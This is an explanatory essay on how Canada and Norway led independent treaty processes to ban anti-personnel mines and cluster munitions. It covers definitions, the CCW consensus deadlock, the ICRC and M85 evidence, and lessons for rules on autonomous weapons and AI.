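# The landmine and cluster munition treaties as precedents for AI rules led by middle powers

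## The two treaties, the states behind them and the states that stayed out

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 each ban one type of conventional weapon. Canada launched the talks that led to the first treaty, and Norway launched those that led to the second. Both are middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that cannot dictate terms to the largest military powers. They worked with governments of similar or smaller size, campaign groups and the Red Cross. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

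People who want international rules for AI cite these cases because willing states twice wrote binding law, each time in under two years, after talks that included the major powers had produced no ban. Many of the same people are also involved in both efforts. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes one community that follows both cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN talks on autonomous weapons failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026.

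### The weapons

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive on or under the ground that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Because the victim sets it off, it kills a farmer as readily as a soldier, and it stays dangerous after the army that laid it has left. Mines are cheap, and armies have used them widely since the Second World War. An estimated six million lie buried in Cambodia, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, and the soldiers who laid them usually kept no record of where. Mines have killed or injured 65,000 Cambodians since 1979.

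A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, known as submunitions, over a wide area. Civilians in that area are at risk during the attack. They remain at risk afterwards because some submunitions fail to explode and lie on the ground for decades, acting much like mines. Laos is the most heavily contaminated country, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

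Both weapons still harm many people. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

### What members must do

The legal definitions are narrower than the everyday ones. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, even those with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it and could kill a person trying to remove it.

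The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed in Dublin defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those for air defense only, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also leaves out a small class of more precise weapons, which must pass five tests at once:

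- the munition contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has a feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails, such as a battery that runs down.

In its background note (2026), the Convention on Cluster Munitions secretariat calls these carve-outs exclusions and says the ban has no exceptions. This means that a weapon passing all five tests does not count as a cluster munition, but members may not use a weapon that does count, even in a military emergency.

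Under both treaties, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapon, or to help anyone else do so. The promise holds in wartime and in self-defense. Members may keep a small number of the weapons to train people in detection and clearance. Neither treaty allows reservations, so a state cannot join while opting out of particular articles. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

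The treaties ban the weapons and also require members to deal with those that already exist and help the people they have hurt, but the two texts differ on these duties.

| Duty | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy stockpiles | Within 4 years, with no provision for extension | Within 8 years, with extensions of up to 4 years |
| Clear contaminated land | Within 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 years | Within 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 years |
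| Help victims | Members "in a position to do so" provide assistance | Each member must assist victims in areas it controls, and members able to help must support it |
| Answer doubts about compliance | Members can request clarification and, by majority vote, send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts | Members can request clarification and may agree on further procedures |

The treaties differ most on help for victims. The 1997 landmine treaty covers it in a paragraph on international aid. The 2008 cluster munition treaty has a separate article on it, which covers medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and social and economic inclusion, and requires a national plan and budget. The 2008 treaty also includes affected families and communities in its definition of victims, and forbids members to treat people injured by cluster munitions better or worse than people injured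 in other ways.

Members of both treaties report on themselves, first within 180 days of being bound and then every year. Neither treaty set up a standing inspectorate, and self-reporting is a fairly weak check. For the cluster treaty, 95% of initial reports have come in, but the rate for annual reports in 2025 was only 60%, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions secretariat.

According to the same note, all 41 members that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, a total of 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 178.5 million submunitions. Clearance has gone more slowly. Of the 18 members that declared contaminated land, 8 have finished clearing it. In 2025 Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* found that no member was on track to meet its clearance obligations by the 2026 review conference. Mine clearance has also fallen behind. In 2014 the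 Mine Ban Treaty's members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but at least 58 states and territories still had anti-personnel mines in the ground that year, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*.

### The CCW and the consensus rule

Before 1997 the only international law specifically on anti-personnel mines was a protocol to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, or CCW, of 1980. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Its mine protocol allows armies to own anti-personnel mines and to lay them within set limits.

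CCW members decide by consensus, without a vote. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, cites the Law of the Sea Convention's definition of consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Any state can therefore block a proposal, even one that a large majority supports. Rutherford traces the spread of this practice to the Cold War, when governments wanted to avoid leaving out large ideological or regional blocs. There is a serious case for consensus, because a rule that the major military powers have accepted is more likely to change what their armies do. However, the text tends to go no further than the least willing state will accept.

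States that are not major powers use the veto too. In 1997 some governments tried to put landmines on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Mexico led the non-aligned countries in blocking the attempt, arguing that nuclear disarmament should come first. Mexico did support a landmine ban, as Rutherford notes, but it preferred to pursue one through the Canadian-led talks because it feared the Conference would take longer.

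CCW members reviewed the mine protocol in 1995 and 1996. They failed to agree in Vienna, then adopted tighter restrictions in Geneva in May 1996 that fell far short of a ban. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, about 40 states in Geneva favored a ban and 57 wanted only limits. On those figures, the ban would have lost a simple majority vote too, so its supporters needed a meeting with different participants as well as a different voting rule.

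They created an independent treaty process, in which willing states hold talks outside the standing UN disarmament bodies and under their own rules. The states that wanted to ban cluster munitions later did the same. CCW members negotiated separately on those weapons for nearly seven weeks in 2008 but did not agree on a text.

### The states and organizations behind the bans

In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that favored a landmine ban, with 50 participating states and 24 observers. At the closing session Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every country to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty, although governments had not yet agreed on a text.

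Austria supplied the first draft of the landmine treaty, and representatives of 111 countries met in Vienna in February 1997 to discuss it. In September, Norway hosted the conference that settled the final wording. A decade later Norway took the lead on cluster munitions, bringing governments to Oslo to commit to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Ireland hosted the final negotiations.

Six non-governmental organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, before any of these government efforts began: Handicap International (now Humanity & Inclusion), Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights, Medico International, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the Mines Advisory Group. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which non-governmental organizations launched in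 2003, played the same role for the cluster munition treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based organization that works to protect victims of war, already had standing with governments as a guardian of the laws of war. Its president publicly backed Axworthy's invitation. Campaigners and the Red Cross took part in the negotiating conferences alongside governments. This was new for the campaigners, since non-governmental organizations had usually had only an advisory role in earlier disarmament talks.

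### From 1992 to 2010

- **October 1992:** Six organizations found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.
- **May 1996:** CCW members tighten their mine protocol without banning mines.
- **October 1996:** Canada launches the Ottawa Process.
- **18 September 1997:** Governments meeting in Oslo adopt the text of the Mine Ban Treaty.
- **3–4 December 1997:** In Ottawa, 122 states sign it.
- **1 March 1999:** The Mine Ban Treaty enters into force.
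- **February 2007:** Norway launches the Oslo Process.
- **30 May 2008:** Governments meeting in Dublin adopt the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.
- **3 December 2008:** The convention opens for signature in Oslo.
- **1 August 2010:** The Convention on Cluster Munitions enters into force.

The place names are confusing because each process is named after the city where it was launched and where states signed the treaty, even if the text was finalized elsewhere. The Ottawa Process produced the landmine treaty, but some 90 countries accepted its text in Oslo, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, and the treaty bears the words "done at Oslo". The Oslo Process was the later set of talks on cluster munitions, and governments adopted its text in Dublin. Canada led the Ottawa Process but not the Oslo Process, which Norway initiated.

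The Mines Advisory Group (MAG) describes the Convention on Cluster Munitions as inspired by the Mine Ban Treaty. The two treaties share much of their wording, including the core list of prohibited acts.

### Members and non-parties

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members as of November 2026, according to ABC News. It had 166 when Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) appeared. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, citing the threat from Russia, and Lebanon has joined. That leaves 35 states outside the treaty.

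The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members. The figure of 124 sometimes given includes 12 states that have signed but not ratified, and so have not accepted the treaty's full obligations. According to Mines Action Canada, Lithuania's withdrawal, the first by any member, took effect in March 2025, and Vanuatu joined that September.

A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, which are called non-parties. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Britain and France belong to both treaties, while the United States, Russia and China belong to neither. India, Pakistan and Israel are also non-parties to both. President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a mine ban (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but the United States stayed out, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

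Some states have accepted one ban and not the other. Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty, although it now says it has suspended its obligations, which the treaty does not permit. It never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norwegian People's Aid reports that Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar and Syria, none of them parties to that convention, used cluster munitions in 2024. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use by any state after joining the convention. The same is no longer true of the Mine Ban Treaty, since Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

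## Choosing what to ban and showing the harm it does

In the early 1990s, governments that kept anti-personnel mines argued that armies needed them and that misuse caused the harm to civilians. The national military experts gathered by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in January 1994 all agreed. They called the mine a legitimate weapon with no workable substitute, said their own forces used it responsibly, and blamed irregular fighters in civil wars for most of the casualties. If they were right, the remedy was better rules for laying mines, and a ban would take the weapon only from armies that used it carefully.

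### From usefulness to harm

Supporters of a ban were at a disadvantage as long as the debate was about whether mines were useful to armies, because armies had the records and the expertise. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), governments seldom backed their claims with facts, partly because almost everyone took the mine's military value for granted.

Campaigners and the ICRC changed the debate by starting with the harm mines did to people after the fighting stopped, which surgeons and mine clearers saw every day. They then asked governments what military benefit could justify that harm.

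The ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, of whom some 900 died. A mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear. UN teams removed roughly 85,000 mines in 1994, while an estimated two to five million new ones were laid. That estimate was rough, but even its low end is more than twenty times the number removed.

In February 1994 the ICRC called for a total ban. The following year it launched a public campaign with a potential audience of over 700 million people, something it had never tried before, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*. Governments still resisted on military grounds at the CCW review that began in 1995, so the ICRC decided to examine those grounds.

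### The Red Cross study of 1996

Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote most of the study. A military historian searched major military libraries for public records of how armies had used mines since 1940, and Blagden added observations from more than a dozen affected countries. Eight active and retired officers, each from a different country, then met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them.

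The study covers 26 conflicts and asks whether armies followed their own rules for mines, and whether the mines worked.

The study found few good examples of armies following the rules. The best were the wars between India and Pakistan, where disciplined armies mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards, partly because both countries wanted the farmland back. Elsewhere, soldiers under fire didn't mark minefields, fences disappeared, and rain or sand moved the mines. Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina had both accepted the CCW's mine protocol, but both were still heavily mined when their wars ended.

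Mines also had a poor record of stopping attackers. Rhodesia laid a 359-kilometer minefield to keep guerrillas out, but could keep watch over it for only a few months, and the guerrillas dug their way through with shovels. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in Kuwait, but an American division broke through the Iraqi positions in two hours after expecting to need 18. In Korea and in the Iran-Iraq war, attacking infantry walked across minefields and accepted the losses.

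Mines also had drawbacks for the armies that used them. The Viet Cong stole American mines and used them against American troops. In 1988 South African engineers persuaded their commanders not to lay a 30-kilometer minefield in northern Namibia because it would have taken months to build and an attacker could have driven around it in about half an hour.

The ICRC found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. It concluded that their limited military value was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences".

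A US Army briefing in August 1995 maintained that the mines saved American soldiers' lives, citing both world wars, Korea and the Gulf. The study's reply, that the briefing had left out Vietnam, doesn't refute this. A mine can protect a position for a night without deciding a war, and few weapons would pass that test. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* lists similarly modest uses, such as shielding friendly troops from an advance or steering attackers into the line of fire. The study did accept that mines could have some tactical value of this sort under demanding conditions, and that part of its case is easier to defend.

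Australia's defense minister, Ian McLachlan, disputed the study's claim that no army in Vietnam kept full records of its minefields. In a letter that the ICRC printed in the study, he wrote that Australian forces had fenced, marked and recorded theirs, and had cleared them before leaving. If he was right, the study was wrong about one army in one war, but the general pattern still holds.

The study's method has weaknesses too. It used only public sources, and historians had written very little about anti-personnel mines, which partly explains its failure to find successes. The ICRC had also backed a ban two years before it published the study, and it invited officers to add their names without recording how many declined. Even Canada's Department of National Defence was still investigating what armies would lose without the mines in *Historical Uses Study* (1999), almost two years after Canada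 signed the treaty.

This mattered less than it would have in a debate about usefulness alone, because the study did not have to prove that mines were useless. In 1994 a panel of military experts had unanimously defended the weapon, and two years later a different panel unanimously called for its elimination. After that, governments could no longer cite military opinion as settled, and the evidence of civilian harm remained.

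### Building on older taboos

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, the political scientist Richard Price (1998) offered an influential explanation of why this worked. He argues that the campaign taught states a new view of their interests, partly by grafting, which means attaching a new prohibition to one that people already accept. He treats landmines as a hard case for the idea that campaigners can shape what governments want, because governments are supposed to decide matters of national security for themselves.

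The older prohibition was on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and governments had long treated poison gas as unacceptable. The ICRC study links mines to this prohibition by describing them as completely indiscriminate once in the ground. It estimates that in fifty years they had probably killed and injured more people than nuclear and chemical weapons combined. A government that condemned gas for its indiscriminate effects then had to explain why mines, which soldiers and children alike could set off, were different.

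Grafting doesn't explain the timing of the mine ban. The rule against indiscriminate attacks was decades old, and armies laid millions of mines while it was in force. The rule had no effect on mines until there were casualty figures and people willing to publicize them.

It also suits some weapons better than others. A mine is indiscriminate because of how it is set off. A gunner or pilot aims a cluster munition, so whether it is indiscriminate depends on how widely it scatters its submunitions and how many of them fail to explode. Both have to be measured, which is why a dispute over failure rates became so important in the Oslo Process.

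### Two ways of drawing the line

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off. Negotiators took the key words, "presence, proximity or contact", from the CCW's mine protocol, so armies already knew what they meant. The words cover mines triggered by pressure plates, tripwires or electronic sensors, whatever the mine's age or quality. The definition includes a charge set off by a tripwire but not the same charge fired by a soldier using a remote control.

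The definition makes no exception for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The ICRC's experts had distrusted these mines because they are dangerous while active, armies may lay them repeatedly in a long war, and the mechanisms may fail. Villagers who can't tell a dead mine from a live one will also stay off the land.

The cluster munition negotiators reached their definition differently, by starting from a ban on the whole category. Any state that wanted to keep a particular weapon had to argue for an exclusion. This put some governments at a disadvantage. The declaration that states adopted at Wellington in February 2008 called for a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and these governments took this to mean that other cluster munitions caused acceptable harm and should stay legal. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty from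 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has a chapter on this period called "Shifting the burden of proof".

The most important exclusion is in Article 2(2)(c), which sets out the five tests for more precise weapons. According to the United Nations text, the tests together are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The table shows the danger each test addresses and how the test applies to the M85, an Israeli artillery submunition that several governments wanted to exempt.

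| Requirement | What it guards against | The M85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Blanketing a wide area and leaving many unexploded items from one strike | 49 in each shell of the type found in Lebanon |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Small bomblets that makers can pack in by the dozen and children can pick up | 292 grams |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | Bomblets that fall blind and explode on whatever they hit | No target sensor |
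| Electronic self-destruction | Live submunitions left on the ground after missing or failing to explode on impact | A burning delay charge, not an electronic device |
| Electronic self-deactivation | A submunition that stays live because self-destruction has failed too | None |

A weapon must meet all five criteria, and the M85 meets none. That outcome was far from certain when the talks began, because the M85 was reputed to be the most reliable submunition of its kind.

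### The M85 in southern Lebanon

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 to fix the high failure rates of older American bomblets. One of these, the M77, failed 5 to 23% of the time in tests, according to Human Rights Watch. Makers of the newer self-destructing types showed customers test failure rates as low as 1%. According to Norwegian People's Aid, these results persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy them. During the Oslo Process, some states proposed banning only cluster munitions without self-destruct mechanisms. Others also wanted a maximum failure rate, such as 1%.

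In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked the claim against what happened in war. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defense research establishment, and Grethe Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, which was campaigning for a ban. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work.

The first signs that M85s failed more often than expected came from Iraq, where British artillery fired 102,802 of them in 2003. Commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail, which would have left about 760 unexploded. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert remembered finding two to four unexploded M85s in the area hit by a single shell, which held 49. That implies a total of about 4,000 to 8,000, but nobody had kept systematic records.

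Lebanon offered better evidence after the war of 2006. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers worked out the number of bomblets from the debris. Each shell leaves behind an empty casing and a base section, so counting those parts shows how many shells landed. Clearance teams then searched on and below the surface for unexploded M85s. At three sites the evidence was good enough for a firm figure:

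- near Aytarun, at least 19 failures from at most 196 bomblets, or 9.6%;
- at a second site near the same village, 17 failures from 147, or 11.5%;
- at Bafliyah, 6 failures from 49, or 12.2%.

In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets failed, or nearly 11%. For every thousand M85s fired, the different failure rates would leave the following numbers unexploded on the ground.

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Unexploded per 1,000 fired |
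| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.74% | British assumption in Iraq | About 7 |
| 1% | Limit that some states proposed for the treaty | 10 |
| 9.6–12.2% | Three sites in southern Lebanon | 96–122 |
| 25% | The whole Bafliyah site, including three shells that opened too low or not at all | 250 |

King and colleagues excluded the three faulty shells at Bafliyah from their main result because they wanted to measure the failure rate of the bomblets, not that of the shells. Unexploded bomblets endanger a farmer whether the bomblet or the shell failed, so their 10% figure understates the danger in that respect.

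The sample is small. It is also biased, as the researchers acknowledged, because a site where every M85 exploded would never have come to their attention. The 10% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of the average failure rate for the whole war. But neither problem makes the 1% claim plausible. If each bomblet had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a shell of 49 would leave six or more unexploded about once in 100,000 firings. The Bafliyah shell left that many, and the other two sites were nearly as bad.

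The M85's design helps explain the failures. The bomblet should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set it off a few seconds later. But this backup relies on the same detonator and the same arming steps as the impact mechanism. When the shell opens in the air, the spinning bomblets fly out, a ribbon on each one unscrews the firing pin, and a small metal slide moves to arm the fuze and light the slow-burning charge. If a neighboring bomblet dents the housing on the way out and the slide sticks, neither mechanism can work. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either mechanism was ready to function.

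The M85 did better in tests than in combat partly because test crews work without the stress of combat. Test ranges also have hard ground, which sets off the impact fuze, so the self-destruct mechanism is rarely tested. But the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard too, and the gunners there were professionals under little pressure, so these reasons don't fully explain the tenfold gap between tests and combat. They do suggest that the M85 would perform even worse in mud, or with old ammunition and poorly trained crews.

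Some makers and governments also made the problem look smaller by quoting a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only the unexploded bomblets that have fully armed. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail in a test, a rate of 7%. If only 35 of the 350 have armed, the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%, and the weapon appears to meet a 1% limit. The other 315 still contain explosives, and sensitivity tests showed that rough handling could arm an M85 bomblet and then set it off.

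Campaigners also argued that a percentage failure rate was the wrong measure, even if accurate. In *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, Østern compared 500 ordinary bombs with 500 cluster bombs carrying 202 submunitions each. At a failure rate of 5%, the ordinary bombs leave 25 unexploded items and the cluster bombs leave 5,050. Israel fired around four million submunitions of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a true 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded.

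This evidence undermined the proposed exemption. The M85 was the best available example of a reliable submunition, so its failure cast doubt on every similar model. A 1% limit in the treaty would also have depended on each government and manufacturer running its own tests, and such tests had just proved misleading. The final text contains no failure-rate limit, and a self-destruct mechanism alone does not exempt a weapon.

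In *NPA calls for renewed commitment to the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Norwegian People's Aid credits the study with helping to bring about this result. The organization is praising its own work, and the war in Lebanon had turned opinion against cluster munitions before the study appeared. Norway and Austria, for example, had already suspended use of their M85s. But the treaty's wording closely follows the study's argument.

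### How a definition can fail

A definition that is too broad drives away states that would otherwise join. If the cluster treaty had banned every munition that releases smaller ones, it would have covered smoke shells, flares and sensor-fuzed weapons, which release a few large submunitions that each search for a vehicle. The five tests exempted sensor-fuzed weapons with little harm to the campaign, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) even recommends them as an alternative to cluster munitions. A landmine ban that covered anti-tank mines would have had a similar problem, because even the officers who endorsed the ICRC study accepted that those mines had military value.

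A definition that is too narrow leaves the weapons governments already own legal and shows manufacturers what to build next. According to King and colleagues, at least 22 countries stockpiled self-destructing bomblets of the M85's general type, which an exemption would have made legal. At the 1995 CCW review, the ICRC observed that many delegations wanted the rules to fit their own weapons.

One word in a definition can change what a ban covers. The CCW protocol of May 1996 covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a maker of a dual-purpose mine could claim that people were not its main target. The Mine Ban Treaty dropped "primarily", and the United States later sought its own change to the definition.

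Manufacturers can also design around the five cluster tests, for instance by using nine submunitions of just over four kilograms each. But the resulting weapon has far fewer submunitions, each of which looks for a target, and an inspector can count and weigh them. A company working to a failure-rate limit, by contrast, needs only favorable test results. Negotiators trying to define autonomous weapons or dangerous AI face a similar choice between features that outsiders can check and performance that the developer measures.

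Lithuania revived the argument for reliable cluster munitions in its withdrawal notice of September 2024, citing better technology and safety mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study a year later in response. The reissue maintains that no weapon on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions, though it offers no new field measurements. The exemption that some states wanted in 2008 might have let Lithuania buy self-destructing cluster munitions and remain a member, but under the definition that states adopted, it had to leave before it could buy any.

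## Leaving a blocked forum and building a coalition

The CCW review that ended in Geneva in May 1996 did not ban landmines, so supporters of a ban looked for another forum. Ten years later, CCW members did not agree to ban cluster munitions either. Both times, one government then announced that it would hold talks outside the CCW. Canada's announcement in 1996 surprised nearly everyone who heard it, whereas Norway spent most of 2006 preparing its own.

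### Ottawa, October 1996

The break with the CCW began during its Geneva session, when 14 governments that wanted a ban met to compare positions and discuss how to get one, according to Rutherford. The Canadian delegation feared that the campaign would fade once everyone went home. As the session closed, the delegation announced that pro-ban governments would meet before the end of the year, The Canadian Encyclopedia reports.

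Canada required governments to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban before they could take part in the conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which recommends the same method for autonomous weapons. Governments that wouldn't endorse it could send observers. The condition may have helped recruit supporters of a ban. Canada's government told Parliament, in a statement on openparliament.ca (1996), that the number of countries committed to a ban had risen from about 14 to over 47 in a year, in time for the conference.

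Delegates agreed on a declaration and a list of practical steps, as they had set out to do. Forty-eight states accepted the declaration, which called for a binding ban at the earliest possible date, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. They couldn't agree on the date. Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000* reported at the time that the United States opposed any deadline and that China declined to send even an observer.

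In the closing speech, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy set a date anyway, inviting governments to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Jody Williams, the landmine campaign's coordinator, recalled in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from Landmines and Non Violence* that few people were prepared for it. Campaigners gave Axworthy a standing ovation, and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the plan at once. *The Ottawa Process*, a paper on lessons for campaign groups, reports that many diplomats were critical and some called the idea foolhardy. The surprise suggests that Canada had not cleared the date with its allies, who had just declined to set one.

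Canada risked its reputation more than its security. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that Canada had few military commitments overseas and had not laid mines in combat since the Korean War. If only a dozen countries had come back to sign, Canada alone would have been embarrassed.

The deadline made it harder for governments to support a ban in principle and do nothing. President Clinton had called in 1994 for the "eventual elimination" of landmines, without setting a date. After Axworthy's speech, a government that had said something similar had 14 months to sign or back away. Rutherford credits the deadline with helping campaigners in Italy, one of the world's leading mine producers, get a commitment from their government, which might otherwise have kept deliberating.

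Canada needed help to meet its own deadline, so it worked with a core group, the small set of governments that plans an independent treaty process, drafts its texts and hosts its meetings. Human Rights Watch lists the other members as Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Five of the eleven were NATO members, which made it harder to dismiss the talks as a project of states with no military interests at stake.

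Canadian officials wanted Austria's draft to be short. Three weeks after the conference, Robert Lawson, a disarmament specialist in Canada's foreign ministry, described the goal as "a very basic, simple text", according to IPS's *Landmines Ban Likely by End of Next Year* (1996). Governments met in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels during the first half of 1997. In Brussels, 97 of the 154 countries present signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only signatories could participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo that September.

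### Norway prepares to leave the CCW

By 2006, CCW members had discussed cluster munitions for years. They had produced only a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of all kinds after a war, which put no limits on cluster munitions themselves. Norway's new coalition government promised in late 2005 to work for international action, and Belgium banned the weapon nationally in February 2006.

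The fullest account of what followed is John Borrie's history for UNIDIR. Borrie advised some of the people involved and Norway paid for the book, so it is a sympathetic insider's account, but it records the organizers' disagreements and miscalculations in some detail.

In March 2006 officials and campaigners met in London to discuss the CCW review conference due that November. Borrie told them the conference could end with members agreeing to negotiate real restrictions, to do nothing, or to keep talking. He thought the third outcome would be the worst, because it would tie up supporters of a treaty for years and anyone who left would be accused of wrecking the CCW's work.

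The Irish and Swedish representatives reacted strongly because they didn't want anyone to undermine the CCW. Two years later, Ireland hosted the conference that adopted the cluster munitions treaty.

Steffen Kongstad, the ambassador in charge of Norway's work on cluster munitions, had learned from the Ottawa Process that Norway would need committed partner governments and a campaign able to press other governments. He looked for both at informal lunches in Geneva. When Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden formally proposed that CCW members negotiate a binding agreement, Norway did not join them. It also wanted a binding agreement, but it did not want to be tied to a CCW process if the proposal succeeded.

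The war in Lebanon that summer made the wait harder to defend. CCW delegates met in Geneva two weeks after the ceasefire, and most of their opening statements didn't mention the war. Campaigners then organized a lunchtime talk by Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance coordination center in southern Lebanon. He showed pictures of unexploded submunitions in village centers, in trees and inside homes. A New Zealand diplomat told Borrie that the aim changed around this time from doing something in the CCW to supporting a binding agreement "in any form".

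### The CCW review of November 2006

Sweden persuaded 25 states, fewer than a quarter of the CCW's members, to call for an agreement banning cluster munitions that pose serious humanitarian hazards. After negotiating with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, Britain instead proposed only one more meeting of experts to "consider further" how existing law applied to weapons such as cluster munitions. The European Union, to which Britain then belonged, proposed a slightly stronger text the same day, but nobody fought for it.

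The conference adopted the British proposal, which was close to the outcome Borrie had warned about. Mexico formally dissociated itself from the decision.

On the second-to-last day of the CCW meeting, Norway's Foreign Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced in Oslo that Norway would hold a conference to start work on a ban. Kongstad repeated the announcement to delegates at the closing session.

### The Oslo Declaration

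Norway used Sweden's list of 25 as the starting point for its invitations. Although Britain had just written the text that Norway was rejecting, Norway wanted it to attend because other NATO members would find it easier to come if a major user of cluster munitions with close ties to the US military was there. Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted in a letter saying that Britain did not want to create a parallel track to the CCW, and underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink. Norway does not appear to have invited the United States.

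The organizers had hoped for about 30 governments in February 2007, and 49 came. Japan and Poland, which had repeatedly defended their stockpiles in the CCW, insisted on attending.

Kongstad and a Mexican colleague, Pablo Macedo, had cut the draft declaration until they thought few governments could refuse it. States that accepted it committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for clearance, stockpile destruction and help for survivors. The declaration also listed the next meetings, in Lima, Vienna and Dublin, so the process would continue whatever happened in the CCW. The core group later added a conference in Wellington.

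The declaration didn't define the weapons it would ban. Germany wanted a definition, and several governments hoped to secure exemptions before negotiations began, but Kongstad put off both issues. Governments that wanted to ban every cluster munition could therefore sign alongside those that hoped to keep their newer models.

Even so, on the last morning nobody knew how many would accept. Delegates from NATO countries stood in the corridors phoning their capitals. In London, Hilary Benn, the minister for international development, was trying to persuade the foreign and defense ministries. Canada spoke first in favor, followed by Italy, Lebanon, Finland and Britain. In the end 46 of the 49 states accepted, all but Japan, Poland and Romania.

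### Running and paying for the Oslo Process

The final core group had seven members: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland had helped with the preparations but gradually withdrew. The Swedish and Swiss governments wanted to keep their own cluster munitions, which they considered reliable. Some core group diplomats doubted at first that the Holy See would add much, but they came to value its contacts in developing countries.

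The seven governments disagreed about important parts of the treaty, but they worked together as a steering committee, setting agendas, chairing sessions and controlling the draft. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian veteran of the Ottawa Process, coordinated the early drafting. In late March 2007, Norway sent its partners a first version that looked much like the Mine Ban Treaty. Peru then circulated a text for the Lima conference, and Austria circulated one for Vienna. The core group decided which suggestions to include in the next version.

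Norway paid for much of this. It funded a program, which the UN Development Programme helped run, that brought delegates from poorer countries to the meetings. It also paid for research, including the M85 study and a global survey of casualties, and for a landmine campaigner to work full time on cluster munitions. Austria and Ireland gave money to the campaign as well. The Diana, Princess of Wales Memorial Fund, a charity, supported one of the campaign's leading member groups.

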